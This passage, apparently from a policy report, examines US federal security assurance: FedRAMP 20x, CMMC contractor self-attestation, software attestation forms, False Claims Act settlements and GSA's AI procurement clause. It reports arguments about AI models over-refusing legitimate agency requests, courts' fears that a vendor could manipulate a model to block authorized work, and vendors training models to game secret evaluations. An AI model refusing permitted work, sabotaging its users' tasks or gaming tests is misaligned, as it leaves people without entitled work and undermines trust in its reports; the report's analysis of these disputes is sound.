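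The Transportation Department's results show that an agency can do all of this. The State Department could not show that it had reviewed the provider's monitoring reports for one of its systems, which it said was because a reorganization had moved the responsible teams. The Small Business Administration produced no vulnerability scans for either system, and some of its security plans were unsigned.

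The Department of Veterans Affairs had no evidence that it collected or reviewed audit logs for either system, although its own directive requires them. The State Department had discovered the 2023 email theft through this kind of log.

Eight systems are too few to represent the government, and because GAO judged agencies by their documents, some may have done work they could not prove. Still, some agencies could not show they had read or collected the evidence, which counts against GSA's view of the program. Agencies do improve when auditors press them. By April 2026, the agencies in GAO's 2023 audit had fully carried out 26 of its 35 recommendations.

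### FedRAMP 20x

In March 2025 GSA announced a new process called FedRAMP 20x. Under the older process, now called Rev5, providers described in writing how they met each control. Under 20x they must demonstrate results, which FedRAMP calls key security indicators. Providers largely choose and justify their own methods, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *Time for a Change*.

Suppose a provider has to show that it encrypts stored files. Under the older process, it might write a paragraph about its encryption policy. Under 20x, it could run a daily program that checks each storage unit and reports any that are unencrypted. The results are machine-readable, so an agency's software can load and analyze them. Providers can host this evidence on their own websites and must keep it up to date.

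A provider also no longer needs an agency to sponsor it, because FedRAMP can certify a service directly, so no single agency has to bear the burden of going first. FedRAMP is letting providers make changes without advance approval if they tell their customers, but it wants them to look for vulnerabilities more often and fix serious ones faster. Waterman has warned that companies unable to fix dangerous flaws quickly should not be allowed to sell to agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026).

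Another aim is to have agencies use ordinary commercial services. FedRAMP acknowledged in its 2025 review that its rules had pushed companies to build separate government versions, which it considered worse and more expensive. Nearly every service it authorized in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 was one of these government versions.

FedRAMP published criteria for prioritizing AI services in August 2025 and added OpenAI's ChatGPT to the priority list two weeks later, according to the change log on its website (FedRAMP, 2026). The second 20x pilot was open only to companies that had passed the first, to prioritized AI services, and to certain tools that FedRAMP considered critical.

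### Pilot results and a record year

The first pilot, for low-impact services, drew 26 complete submissions between May and August 2025. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that demand was higher than expected and that staff finished reviewing only 13 submissions during that phase. FedRAMP's annual figures show 13 authorizations under 20x by the end of September, so the program seems to have rejected few or none of the services it finished reviewing. The reviews might have been easy, or staff might have started with the strongest submissions.

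The second pilot covered moderate-impact services and ran from November 2025 to March 2026. It produced an initial eight authorizations from 14 submissions, according to FedRAMP's *Timeline*. FedRAMP (2026) concluded that automated checks fitted into providers' existing tools, and that reviews went faster when an assessor had already examined the code behind the checks. But assessors were unsure how deep and broad their testing should be.

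FedRAMP completed 144 authorizations in fiscal year 2025. It had reached 114 by July, more than double the previous year's total, according to GSA (2025). Of the 144 authorizations, 131 came through the older process, although officials often mention the record together with 20x. Most of the increase therefore came from assigning nearly the whole staff to the backlog and narrowing the final review, which took less than 30 days by September.

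ProPublica reported in 2026 that FedRAMP had about two dozen employees left after cuts by the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency, and that its annual budget of $10 million was the lowest in a decade. Some former FedRAMP workers said the program had become little more than a rubber stamp for industry. FedRAMP had called hiring and keeping qualified staff its biggest risk, with nearly ten full-time posts unfilled in September 2025.

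GSA put FedRAMP's director, Waterman, on leave for a few weeks in the summer of 2026 over a social media post that said the hiring preference for veterans hampered technical recruitment (Newhouse, 2026, *GSA official put on leave for social media post*). He was back by late August.

### The 2026 rules

FedRAMP published its Consolidated Rules for 2026 in June and opened 20x to all cloud providers over the summer. The rules replace the three impact levels with four classes. They also replace "authorization" with "certification" to distinguish FedRAMP's decision from an agency's own approval, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). This fits GSA's view that agencies make the real decision.

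The counts below come from Will (2026), *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, and list the pilots separately from certifications under the final rules.

| Class | Closest earlier level | 20x certifications, early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | None; a new entry level | 7 |
| B | Low | 12 from the pilot |
| C | Moderate | 1, plus about 14 from the pilot |
| D | High | None |

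Perplexity, an AI search company, received the only full Class C certification. ChatGPT had a pilot certification in the same class, and Google's Gemini for Government had one in Class B. Nearly 100 other products had started the process, including some from Anthropic.

These figures show supply but give little evidence of use. FedRAMP says agencies already use the pilot products widely, but admits it lacks the data to show this in its marketplace. In July 2026 it also stopped publishing how many agencies had reused each authorization.

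All providers must follow the new rules from January 1, 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). FedRAMP will stop accepting applications under the older process in June 2027, but existing certifications will last until at least the end of 2028.

### Would 20x have prevented the GCC High problem?

The new process should make it easier to refuse a product. A 30-day review gives a service much less time to spread among agencies than a five-year review does. Direct certification also lets FedRAMP examine a service before any agency depends on it, whereas the Justice Department had already committed to GCC High by the time it reached FedRAMP.

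Other changes could bring the problem back. FedRAMP (2026) said in a July update that the classes are meant to let providers increase their investment and assurance as agency interest grows. This helps small companies, but a product might become popular at a low class and then be hard to turn down at a higher one. Agencies can also commit to a product before it is certified. Edwards (2026) reports in *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* that Veterans Affairs told vendors in July 2026 that they did not need an existing certification to win a cloud contract.

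Automated evidence would have helped with some of the faults in GCC High. Regular scan results could have revealed slow repairs in 2020, four years before the second team found them. Automated checks would have been less useful for showing how data was encrypted as it traveled, which the diagrams were supposed to do, because a provider can only write checks for the parts of a system it knows about. If Microsoft's engineers could not map where data traveled, their checks might have confirmed encryption on every known route and missed the others. An automated check of the email service in 2023 would probably have missed the forged passes, because Microsoft had not noticed that a consumer key could open agency accounts.

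The freedom to choose methods may also revive Bergin's complaint that nobody had defined what counted as enough. Common data formats would settle how a provider presents its evidence, but not how much of the system the evidence must cover. FedRAMP still has few people with the technical skill to decide that.

Agencies may not use the new data either. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP 2026* (2026), a consultancy's summary of a FedRAMP meeting, reports providers' objection that agencies are not ready for machine-readable evidence. FedRAMP replied that agencies cannot justify buying software to read the evidence until it exists. That is reasonable, but the State Department had no process for discussing reports with its provider, and software would not have made it review them.

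Since July 2026, FedRAMP has been able to mark a certified service in its marketplace as "in remediation" and show that it is under a corrective action plan. This change is less prominent than the others but may help more with products already in wide use. GCC High's reviewers thought they had to either refuse authorization or grant it with warnings in a cover report. A public mark puts pressure on the provider without cutting off its customers, but only if FedRAMP is willing to use it against a company as large as Microsoft.

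FedRAMP has not yet handled a case like GCC High under 20x. Agencies use GCC High for data whose loss could be catastrophic, which corresponds to Class D, and FedRAMP was still proposing requirements for a Class D pilot in October 2026. FedRAMP staff will eventually have to decide whether large services already in use across the government qualify under the new rules. They will be able to ask for better evidence than Conrad's team received, but rejecting such a service will be just as disruptive as rejecting GCC High would have been.

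## Supplier attestations and legal liability, 2013 to 2026

The programs described so far mostly relied on somebody to examine a product or service for the government. Examining everything suppliers do is impractical. The Defense Department buys from about 200,000 companies, many of which keep sensitive information on their own networks. The government turned to self-attestation for these networks, and later for the methods software companies use to write code. The supplier signs a statement that it meets a requirement, and no outsider tests the claim. If the statement is false, the supplier may have to pay damages.

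Self-attestation avoids the queues that slowed evaluations under the Orange Book and FIPS 140, and it puts responsibility on the people who know the system best. But a supplier can sign without checking, and the government may never find out.

### Defense contractors on their own word

In November 2013, the Defense Department began including clauses in its contracts that required contractors to protect sensitive technical information. Since 2016, it has required them to meet the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). NIST SP 800-171 is a standard for protecting controlled unclassified information, which is unclassified but restricted by law or government policy. The requirements apply to contractors' own systems, so meeting them does not make the products they sell any safer.

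For years the department took contractors' word that they complied. In 2019 its Inspector General reported that they did not consistently implement the requirements.

Contractors' self-reported scores were also poor. A company that meets all 110 requirements scores 110, and one that meets none scores −203, because companies lose more points for missing the more important requirements. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) describes a yearly survey by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services. The average reported score was below zero until 2025, when it reached 33. Many companies apparently knew they were not meeting the security terms of their contracts.

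### Adding outside assessment

The Department of Defense created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check whether contractors were complying with its cybersecurity requirements. Small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the department's suppliers, objected to the complexity and cost, so the department announced a simpler version in November 2021. The final version has three levels.

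| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The contractor or, if the information is defense-related, an accredited outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | Critical controlled unclassified information | The same 110 plus 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

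Contractors at every CMMC level must also affirm each year that they still comply. A contractor can pass Level 2 conditionally with a score of 80% but must close the remaining gaps within 180 days, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025).

The department planned to introduce the program in four phases over three years. Phase I began on November 10, 2025, and relied on self-assessment. Phase II would have made outside assessments a condition of many contracts from November 10, 2026.

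The program had few assessors for so many companies. GAO counted 92 authorized assessment firms in December 2025. Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's record of the program, lists 103 firms and 1,074 Level 2 certifications by the end of March 2026. Many of the department's suppliers would never have needed a certificate, but the gap was still large. GAO warned that the department had not documented a plan for a shortage of assessors, and that frequent waivers could undermine the program.

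Four months later the department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, suspended the requirement for everyone. Its July 13 announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026), blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" for driving innovative companies out of defense work. Officials told contracting officers to remove the requirement for outside assessments from current solicitations, and from existing contracts at their next renewal or amendment. Contractors still had to assess themselves and protect the data.

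The department cited Small Business Administration estimates of about $593,800 for a company that gets an outside certification and $388,600 for one that assesses itself. The department's own earlier estimates for an assessment ranged from $4,042 to $117,768. The Small Business Administration's figures probably include the cost of meeting the requirements. If so, about two-thirds of the expense comes from obligations that the suspension left in place.

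Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, defended the change by saying that "compliance doesn't equal security" and that an assessment shows a company's condition only at one moment (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). This is true, but a self-assessment every three years has the same limitation. Davies also noted that CMMC did not deal with attacks on factory machinery, which could stop a supplier from producing anything.

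Contractors also complained that government offices mark controlled information inconsistently, so a company may not know which of its data the rules cover. It then has to guess which computers to include in its self-assessment before it can sign an accurate statement.

A task force received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and Davies said over half supported the pause. Many responses came from companies that would have had to pay for assessments, so this support is weak evidence about the assessments' value. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that in late October the task force outlined short- and medium-term steps for the program. The move to mandatory outside assessments planned for November 10 apparently did not happen.

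Some large contractors have kept pressing their own suppliers to get certified. In April 2026, L3Harris Missile Solutions asked suppliers that needed certification for proof of it by July 30, and the July memos contained no instruction for such companies to drop their own requirements. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to a later survey by Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments, already had Level 2 certification or were still working toward it. A mandate can therefore keep some of its effect after the government suspends it, once large private buyers have built it into their purchasing.

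### Software companies and the common form

In 2020 Russian hackers got into federal agencies' networks through software from SolarWinds, a Texas company. They had tampered with the company's process for building updates, so customers installed the malicious code when they updated the software. Testing the finished product's features would probably not have revealed it.

President Biden responded in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028, which called for rules on how the government's suppliers develop software. In September 2022 OMB told agencies, in memo M-22-18, to get a self-attestation from software producers before using their products. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote a common form for these attestations. A company executive had to confirm, among other things, that the company protected the computers on which it built its software, tracked where its code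 came from and used automated tools to look for vulnerabilities. A company that could not sign could submit a plan for closing the gaps or rely on an assessment by an accredited FedRAMP assessor.

The form covered some of what the Common Criteria had neglected, such as the use of automated tools. The 2006 review of the American scheme had criticized it for not requiring evaluators to use them. But the form described a company's methods, not how well they worked. A company could run a scanner, ignore many of its warnings and still have grounds for signing.

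In January 2025, President Biden issued Executive Order 14144 to make the form harder to sign carelessly. It called for contract rules requiring vendors to send CISA their attestations with supporting evidence, which CISA would check. President Trump removed those provisions in June 2025 with Executive Order 14306. Agencies still had to collect the original forms until January 23, 2026, when OMB withdrew M-22-18 and its 2023 update.

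OMB called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said that it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). There was no published evidence that the form had made software safer, but the deadline for collecting it for all covered software had passed only in September 2024, which left little time to gather any.

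The new memo from OMB's director, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), made each agency head responsible for the security of the agency's software and hardware. According to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified*, agencies may still ask for the form, but they may also write their own requirements. This lets an agency ask for more where the risk is higher. But a vendor may then have to answer different questions from each agency, which is the kind of duplication FedRAMP was created to reduce.

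### How durable is executive policy?

The common form rested on executive orders and OMB memos, so a new administration could withdraw it without a vote in Congress. Vendors know this, and a company that expects a rule to disappear after the next election has less reason to change how it develops software.

A formal regulation does not fully prevent officials from suspending a security requirement. The Defense Department suspended outside CMMC assessments with two memos, even though it had put the program through years of rulemaking and Congress had passed a law in 2019 requiring a cybersecurity framework for defense contractors. The regulations remained in place, but officials controlled what went into each contract.

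A more specific law gives officials less discretion. In 2002 Congress repealed the power to waive FIPS 140, and agencies have had no legal way to exempt themselves since. Executive policy can also last when few people object, as FedRAMP did for more than a decade under an OMB memo. But CMMC and the common form had powerful critics, and few agencies or suppliers depended on them because they had been in force only briefly.

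### How a false statement becomes damages

Liability for false statements rests on a much older law, the False Claims Act of 1863, which Congress passed to deal with fraud by suppliers in the Civil War. It applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government payment. For a cybersecurity case, the argument usually runs as follows:

1. A contract requires certain protections, and the company states or implies that it has them.
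2. The company sends an invoice, although it knows that the protections are missing. Deliberately avoiding the facts or recklessly disregarding them also counts as knowledge, but an honest mistake does not.
3. The missing protections were material, meaning important enough to affect the government's decision to pay.
4. The company then owes up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

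The government may argue that it paid for secure handling of its data and did not get it. It does not have to show that hackers stole anything. The size of the loss is harder to establish, since the contractor may have delivered good engineering work even though it used an insecure network.

Private individuals can also sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. This gives employees a reason to report false statements that outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

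Materiality can be hard to prove. In a 2016 case about a health clinic's unqualified staff, the Supreme Court held that paying in full despite knowing about a violation is strong evidence that the government did not consider the violation material. An agency that tolerates missing protections may therefore make it harder to sue over them later.

In 2021 the Justice Department announced an initiative to use the Act against contractors that misrepresented their cybersecurity, as ProPublica recounts. Three settlements show how such cases arise:

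- Aerojet Rocketdyne, a maker of rocket engines, agreed in 2022 to pay $9 million over allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements in federal contracts. A former employee had brought the case and received $2.61 million.
- MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor, agreed to pay $4.6 million in March 2025. It had reported a score of 104 in January 2021. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142, but it did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government had served it with a subpoena.
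- LOGZONE, an Alabama company with two Navy contracts, agreed to pay $507,144 in June 2026. It had allegedly gone without important protections from May 2021 to March 2025. Government assessors gave it a score of −170, according to Secureframe.

In each case, someone with access to the company's systems or records had checked its claims. A company can be held liable for a false attestation, but that still depends on an insider, a consultant or a government assessor revealing the falsehood.

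Individuals can also face criminal charges. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee, according to ProPublica. Prosecutors allege that she misled agencies about how secure Accenture's cloud platform was and whether it met FedRAMP's requirements. She pleaded not guilty. The department did not charge Accenture, which says it reported the matter to the government itself. Even without a conviction, the case gives employees a personal reason to be careful about what they tell FedRAMP.

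### Did liability change behaviour?

The best available figures come from CyberSheath's May 2026 survey of 302 defense contractors. The average reported score rose from 33 to 51 in a year, while the share of contractors who were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate fell from 89% to 65%.

The higher scores may reflect better security, since respondents also reported using more protective tools, but some companies may have raised their scores without improving their security. The fall in confidence might be a good sign if contractors had begun checking claims they once signed without much thought.

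Fear of lawsuits is only one possible cause. When contractors answered the survey, they still expected outside assessments to begin in November, and 52% feared losing contracts if they did not comply. The effects of liability and of the coming assessments can't be separated in the survey data. The survey also relies on self-reports, and its publisher profits when contractors worry about compliance.

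The LOGZONE settlement suggests that the financial threat to a small company may be modest. LOGZONE paid $507,144, less than the Small Business Administration's estimate for getting an outside certification. Complying through self-assessment is estimated to cost $388,600, which would be cheaper than risking a penalty of LOGZONE's size only if the chance of getting caught were above about 77%. The real chance is probably much lower, because there are so few outside assessments. This comparison is rough because it leaves out legal fees and lost business, and settlements vary with the size of the contracts.

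The government may soon rely on self-attestation more widely. In June 2026 the council that writes federal purchasing rules proposed extending requirements for protecting controlled information to nearly all federal contractors, including those that work only for civilian agencies. They would attest to their own compliance, with no outside assessment.

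## Purchasing rules for AI, 2023 to 2026

Federal rules for buying artificial intelligence also depend heavily on what suppliers disclose about their own products. Two presidents have issued such rules since 2023, and in 2026 GSA wrote a standard contract clause for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. None of these rules so far includes a testable criterion for how safely a model behaves. Such a criterion would specify a property, a way to check for it and a result that counts as failure, as FIPS 140 does for cryptography.

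### From risk management to "unbiased AI"

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed OMB to write rules for agencies' use of AI and to make agencies' contracts consistent with those rules. OMB's memo M-24-10, from March 2024, required agencies using AI that could affect people's rights or safety to assess the likely harm, test the system in realistic conditions and monitor it afterwards. A second memo that autumn, M-24-18, covered purchasing. It directed agencies to write contracts that would get them the information they needed from vendors, including how the vendors had trained and tested their models.

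These memos required testing but left each agency to decide what result was good enough. Some discretion was unavoidable, because a program that flags suspicious tax returns needs different tests from one that reads X-rays. But a vendor had no fixed standard to build to, and two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same product.

M-24-18 had little time to affect purchasing. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The memo's main terms applied to new solicitations from late March, and on April 3 OMB replaced both memos with M-25-21 and M-25-22.

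The new memos kept much of the old approach despite the change of president. Under M-25-21, agencies still had to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and provide human oversight, though an agency's chief AI officer could waive these steps. Neither M-25-21 nor M-25-22 set a passing score for AI systems. M-25-22 directed agencies to prefer American products, avoid becoming dependent on one vendor, and stop vendors from training models on nonpublic government data without consent.

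In July 2025, Executive Order 14319 added a requirement that agencies buy only language models that followed two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. That December, OMB told agencies in memo M-26-04 to put the principles into their contracts and to collect basic documents from vendors, such as the acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's abilities and limits.

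This was a purchasing mandate in the strict sense, but OMB did not supply a test for compliance. An agency can measure accuracy with questions that have settled answers, but neutrality is harder to measure because the result depends on which answers the tester considers neutral. Truthfulness matters for safety because officials may act on a false answer, but a model could satisfy both principles and still help a user plan an attack.

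### GSA's contract clause

GSA runs standing contracts that many agencies buy from, so its standard terms reach a large part of the federal market. On March 6, 2026, it published a draft of clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, GSA based the draft on M-25-22 and at first gave companies only two weeks to comment.

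The draft covered AI that a contractor sold to the government or used to do the work. It banned foreign AI, including foreign components, and overrode the vendor's commercial terms. It also made the contractor responsible for the developer of any model the contractor resold. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* reports strong criticism from industry, especially of the scope and the foreign AI ban.

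GSA published a second draft in June and took comments until August 3 (GSA, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). It then issued the clause in a memo, RGO-2026-01, effective October 19. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes the memo as a deviation from GSA's normal regulations that lasts until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. GSA can therefore change the clause almost as easily as OMB withdrew the software attestation memos.

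The table compares the three versions. The June column relies on Will, comments by the government contractors' trade association PSC (2026), and summaries by two law firms, Crowell & Moring (*GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026) and PilieroMazza.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | October clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI sold to the government or used to perform a contract | Language models that process government data | Language models the government buys; usually not a contractor's internal tools |
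| Foreign AI | Banned | Screening based on risk | Some exceptions for open-source components and fully open models |
| Bias | "Commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles | Unbiased AI principles | "Reasonable efforts" to make answers factual and objective |
| Suspension of use | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Same | At any time |
| Vendor's bill for removing a model after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, for breaking the unbiased AI principles | Capped | At most 25% of the affected order |

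The clause is most specific about government data. Under the March draft, the government owned whatever its staff typed into a model and whatever the model produced. Vendors could not use this data to train models or guide their business decisions. They had to log each time an employee looked at it and delete it when the contract ended. An auditor can check much of this by reading the logs, though it would be hard to prove that a vendor had never trained on a particular document.

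The October clause adds protection for "government usage context", meaning records that reveal how the government works. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that a set of records can qualify even if no single record is revealing. A vendor might otherwise learn about a secret project from a sudden rise in one office's use of a model.

Industry got many, but not all, of the changes it wanted. PSC welcomed the June draft's protection of contractors' intellectual property and its softer approach to foreign ownership. It still wanted a narrower scope and a phased start, and it objected to passing duties down to developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Such a developer may have no contract with the company selling the service, so it has little reason to accept the government's terms. Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that obligations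 should depend on who handles the data, not on who wrote the model. In October, GSA largely adopted this approach by limiting the duties to subcontractors that handle government data. But its exception from the foreign-control rules covers only models whose developers also publish their code and training data, so ordinary open-weight models do not qualify.

### A right to test without a pass mark

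The clause lets the government run automated tests on a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content", and anything else it chooses. This goes further than the software attestation form, because the buyer can examine the product itself. The March draft required vendors to provide the tools to run these tests on the model as government employees used it.

But the clause does not define safety or set a passing score. Under the March draft, the government could also keep its questions and methods secret. Secrecy helps because a vendor that knows the questions can train its model to answer them well without otherwise improving it, but it also prevents vendors from checking their products before offering them for sale. The FIPS 140 tests could be public because passing them shows that a module can do the calculation, whereas a language model may behave differently when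 someone rewords a question.

Vendors have two deadlines for reporting problems to agencies. One gives them seven days to report a material change that significantly weakens a model's safety guardrails, increases its bias or makes it perform worse. In the March draft, the seven days ran from when the vendor identified the change, so an agency might have used the weakened model for some time before being told. The notice would still be useful, because vendors update their models often and an agency might otherwise miss the change.

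The seven-day rule comes closest to a safety requirement, but it only compares a model with its own earlier version. A careful company may have to send a notice whenever it relaxes a guardrail, even if its model remains safer than one from a company that has nothing to report because it never built strong guardrails.

The other deadline, 72 hours, applied in the March draft to security incidents, such as a suspected theft of data. The October clause gives contractors 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause itself, according to Wiley. To show compliance, they can use subcontractors' attestations and records of their own checks, much as software suppliers did under the common form. Violations of the data rules should be fairly easy to recognize, but it will be harder to show that a company failed to make "reasonable efforts" to keep its model objective.

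The March draft also asked vendors to make a reasonable effort to give agencies 30 days with a major new version before retiring the old one. An agency with staff and tests ready can use that time to test the new version while the old one is still available.

GSA has been working on evaluation methods with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that tests advanced models. That work could supply some of what the clause lacks. Agencies could then share tests, much as they share FedRAMP reviews, but somebody would still have to decide which results should stop a purchase. FedRAMP prioritizes some AI services, but its reviews cover the cloud service's security, not the model's behavior.

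### The ban on refusals

One sentence in the March draft would have limited vendors' safeguards by stating that an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The same paragraph gave the government a license to use the system for any lawful purpose.

There is a practical case for such a rule, because safeguards written for the general public can hinder experts who have legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous subjects. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some requests from the agency's staff. Anthropic, which makes Claude, worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem without a contractual ban on refusals.

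It is unclear how much the ban would have changed. The draft also said that vendors did not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Models learn many of their refusals in training, which stores them in the weights. A vendor might therefore have had to switch off separate filters and ignore its own usage policy, but not remove the trained refusals. An agency might have disagreed, since the sentence banned refusals whatever their cause.

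GSA seems to have dropped the ban on refusals, though the evidence is indirect. The March draft contained the ban in its license, which PSC reported was narrower in the June draft, and Will's account of the October clause does not mention a ban. The October clause still takes precedence over any conflicting vendor policy, but if it no longer forbids refusals, a vendor's policy of refusing certain requests would not automatically conflict with it.

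Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the March draft followed the government's public break with Anthropic. The Defense Department had demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, which is almost the same right the draft clause would give the government.

### Anthropic's two limits

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave its commercial customers, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

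These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means to stop a prohibited use. The department had accepted the limits at first, and it had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In the fall of 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to add similar language to all its AI contracts. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two.

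Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI could do things that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law was not enough protection. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits on these uses.

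The department held that the military should decide how to use its tools, within the law, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, also worried about what would happen during an operation. He said that in a December meeting the company's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. A commander could hardly rely on a system that might require such a call. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, though Amodei later told the department that the company did not object to that use.

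Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or obtain Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Anthropic refused on February 26.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave departments that depended on them six months to comply. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on work unrelated to defense. He signed a formal designation on March 3, and the department's chief information officer then ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

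### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The district court in California considered the first, a 2010 law that lets the department exclude suppliers who might sabotage national security systems. Parloff recounts in the legal publication Lawfare that Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. She ruled for Anthropic on August 27.

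Lin held that the law covered covert sabotage by an adversary, not an open disagreement over contract terms. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could shut Claude off during an operation, and argued instead that the company might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin found no evidence for this in the record, and noted that the department and its contractors tested each new version before use. Michael had also written to Amodei the day after the designation that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

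Judge Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She wrote that the department was free to choose another AI supplier, but she objected to the wider penalties.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25 under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law's definition of supply-chain risk covers manipulation by any person, not only by an adversary as in the 2010 law. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems posed a risk covered by the Act (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's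 design" to keep it from doing authorized work (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the appeals hearing in May, Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". These are good reasons for caution with any language model, so they do not explain why the department excluded only one vendor. In California, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models.

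The remaining issue was the department's distrust of Anthropic. The appeals court majority largely deferred to Hegseth's judgment of the company, while Lin wanted evidence that it might commit sabotage. A supplier that insists on limits has given some sign that it might resist certain uses. But it has also stated its objections openly, and the department can avoid the risk by buying from someone else.

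The appeals court's decision lets the department keep removing Claude and bar its use in defense work. Lin's ruling still applies to the broader ban on business with contractors and to several civilian agencies' orders to stop using Claude. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarizes the company's argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

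As of November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to do so because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

### When a buyer wants fewer safeguards

Earlier mandates set a minimum that vendors could exceed, whereas a demand for "all lawful uses" limits the restrictions a vendor may place on its customer. The government can use its purchasing power for either purpose.

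People can reasonably disagree about which choice is safer. In the department's view, a tool that might refuse an order puts soldiers at risk, and Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do. Anthropic's view is that a developer knows better than its customer how its model fails, and that the law does not yet account for what the model makes possible. Neither side could settle the dispute with a test result, because there was no agreed measure of how reliable a model must be before it controls a weapon.

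Competition helped the department. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. OpenAI reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" with the department. Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked, but he was criticizing a rival, so the memo is weak evidence of how well OpenAI's safeguards work. Still, the episode shows that a vendor that insists on a limit can lose the business to one that accepts the buyer's terms.

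Other parts of the industry were uneasy about the penalty. TechNet and three other technology trade groups filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, and employees of OpenAI and Google also filed in support, in their personal capacities. The Clearinghouse's record of the case lists one brief supporting the government, from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute. Companies can oppose the penalty without supporting Anthropic's limits, because any of them might someday have a contract dispute with the department.

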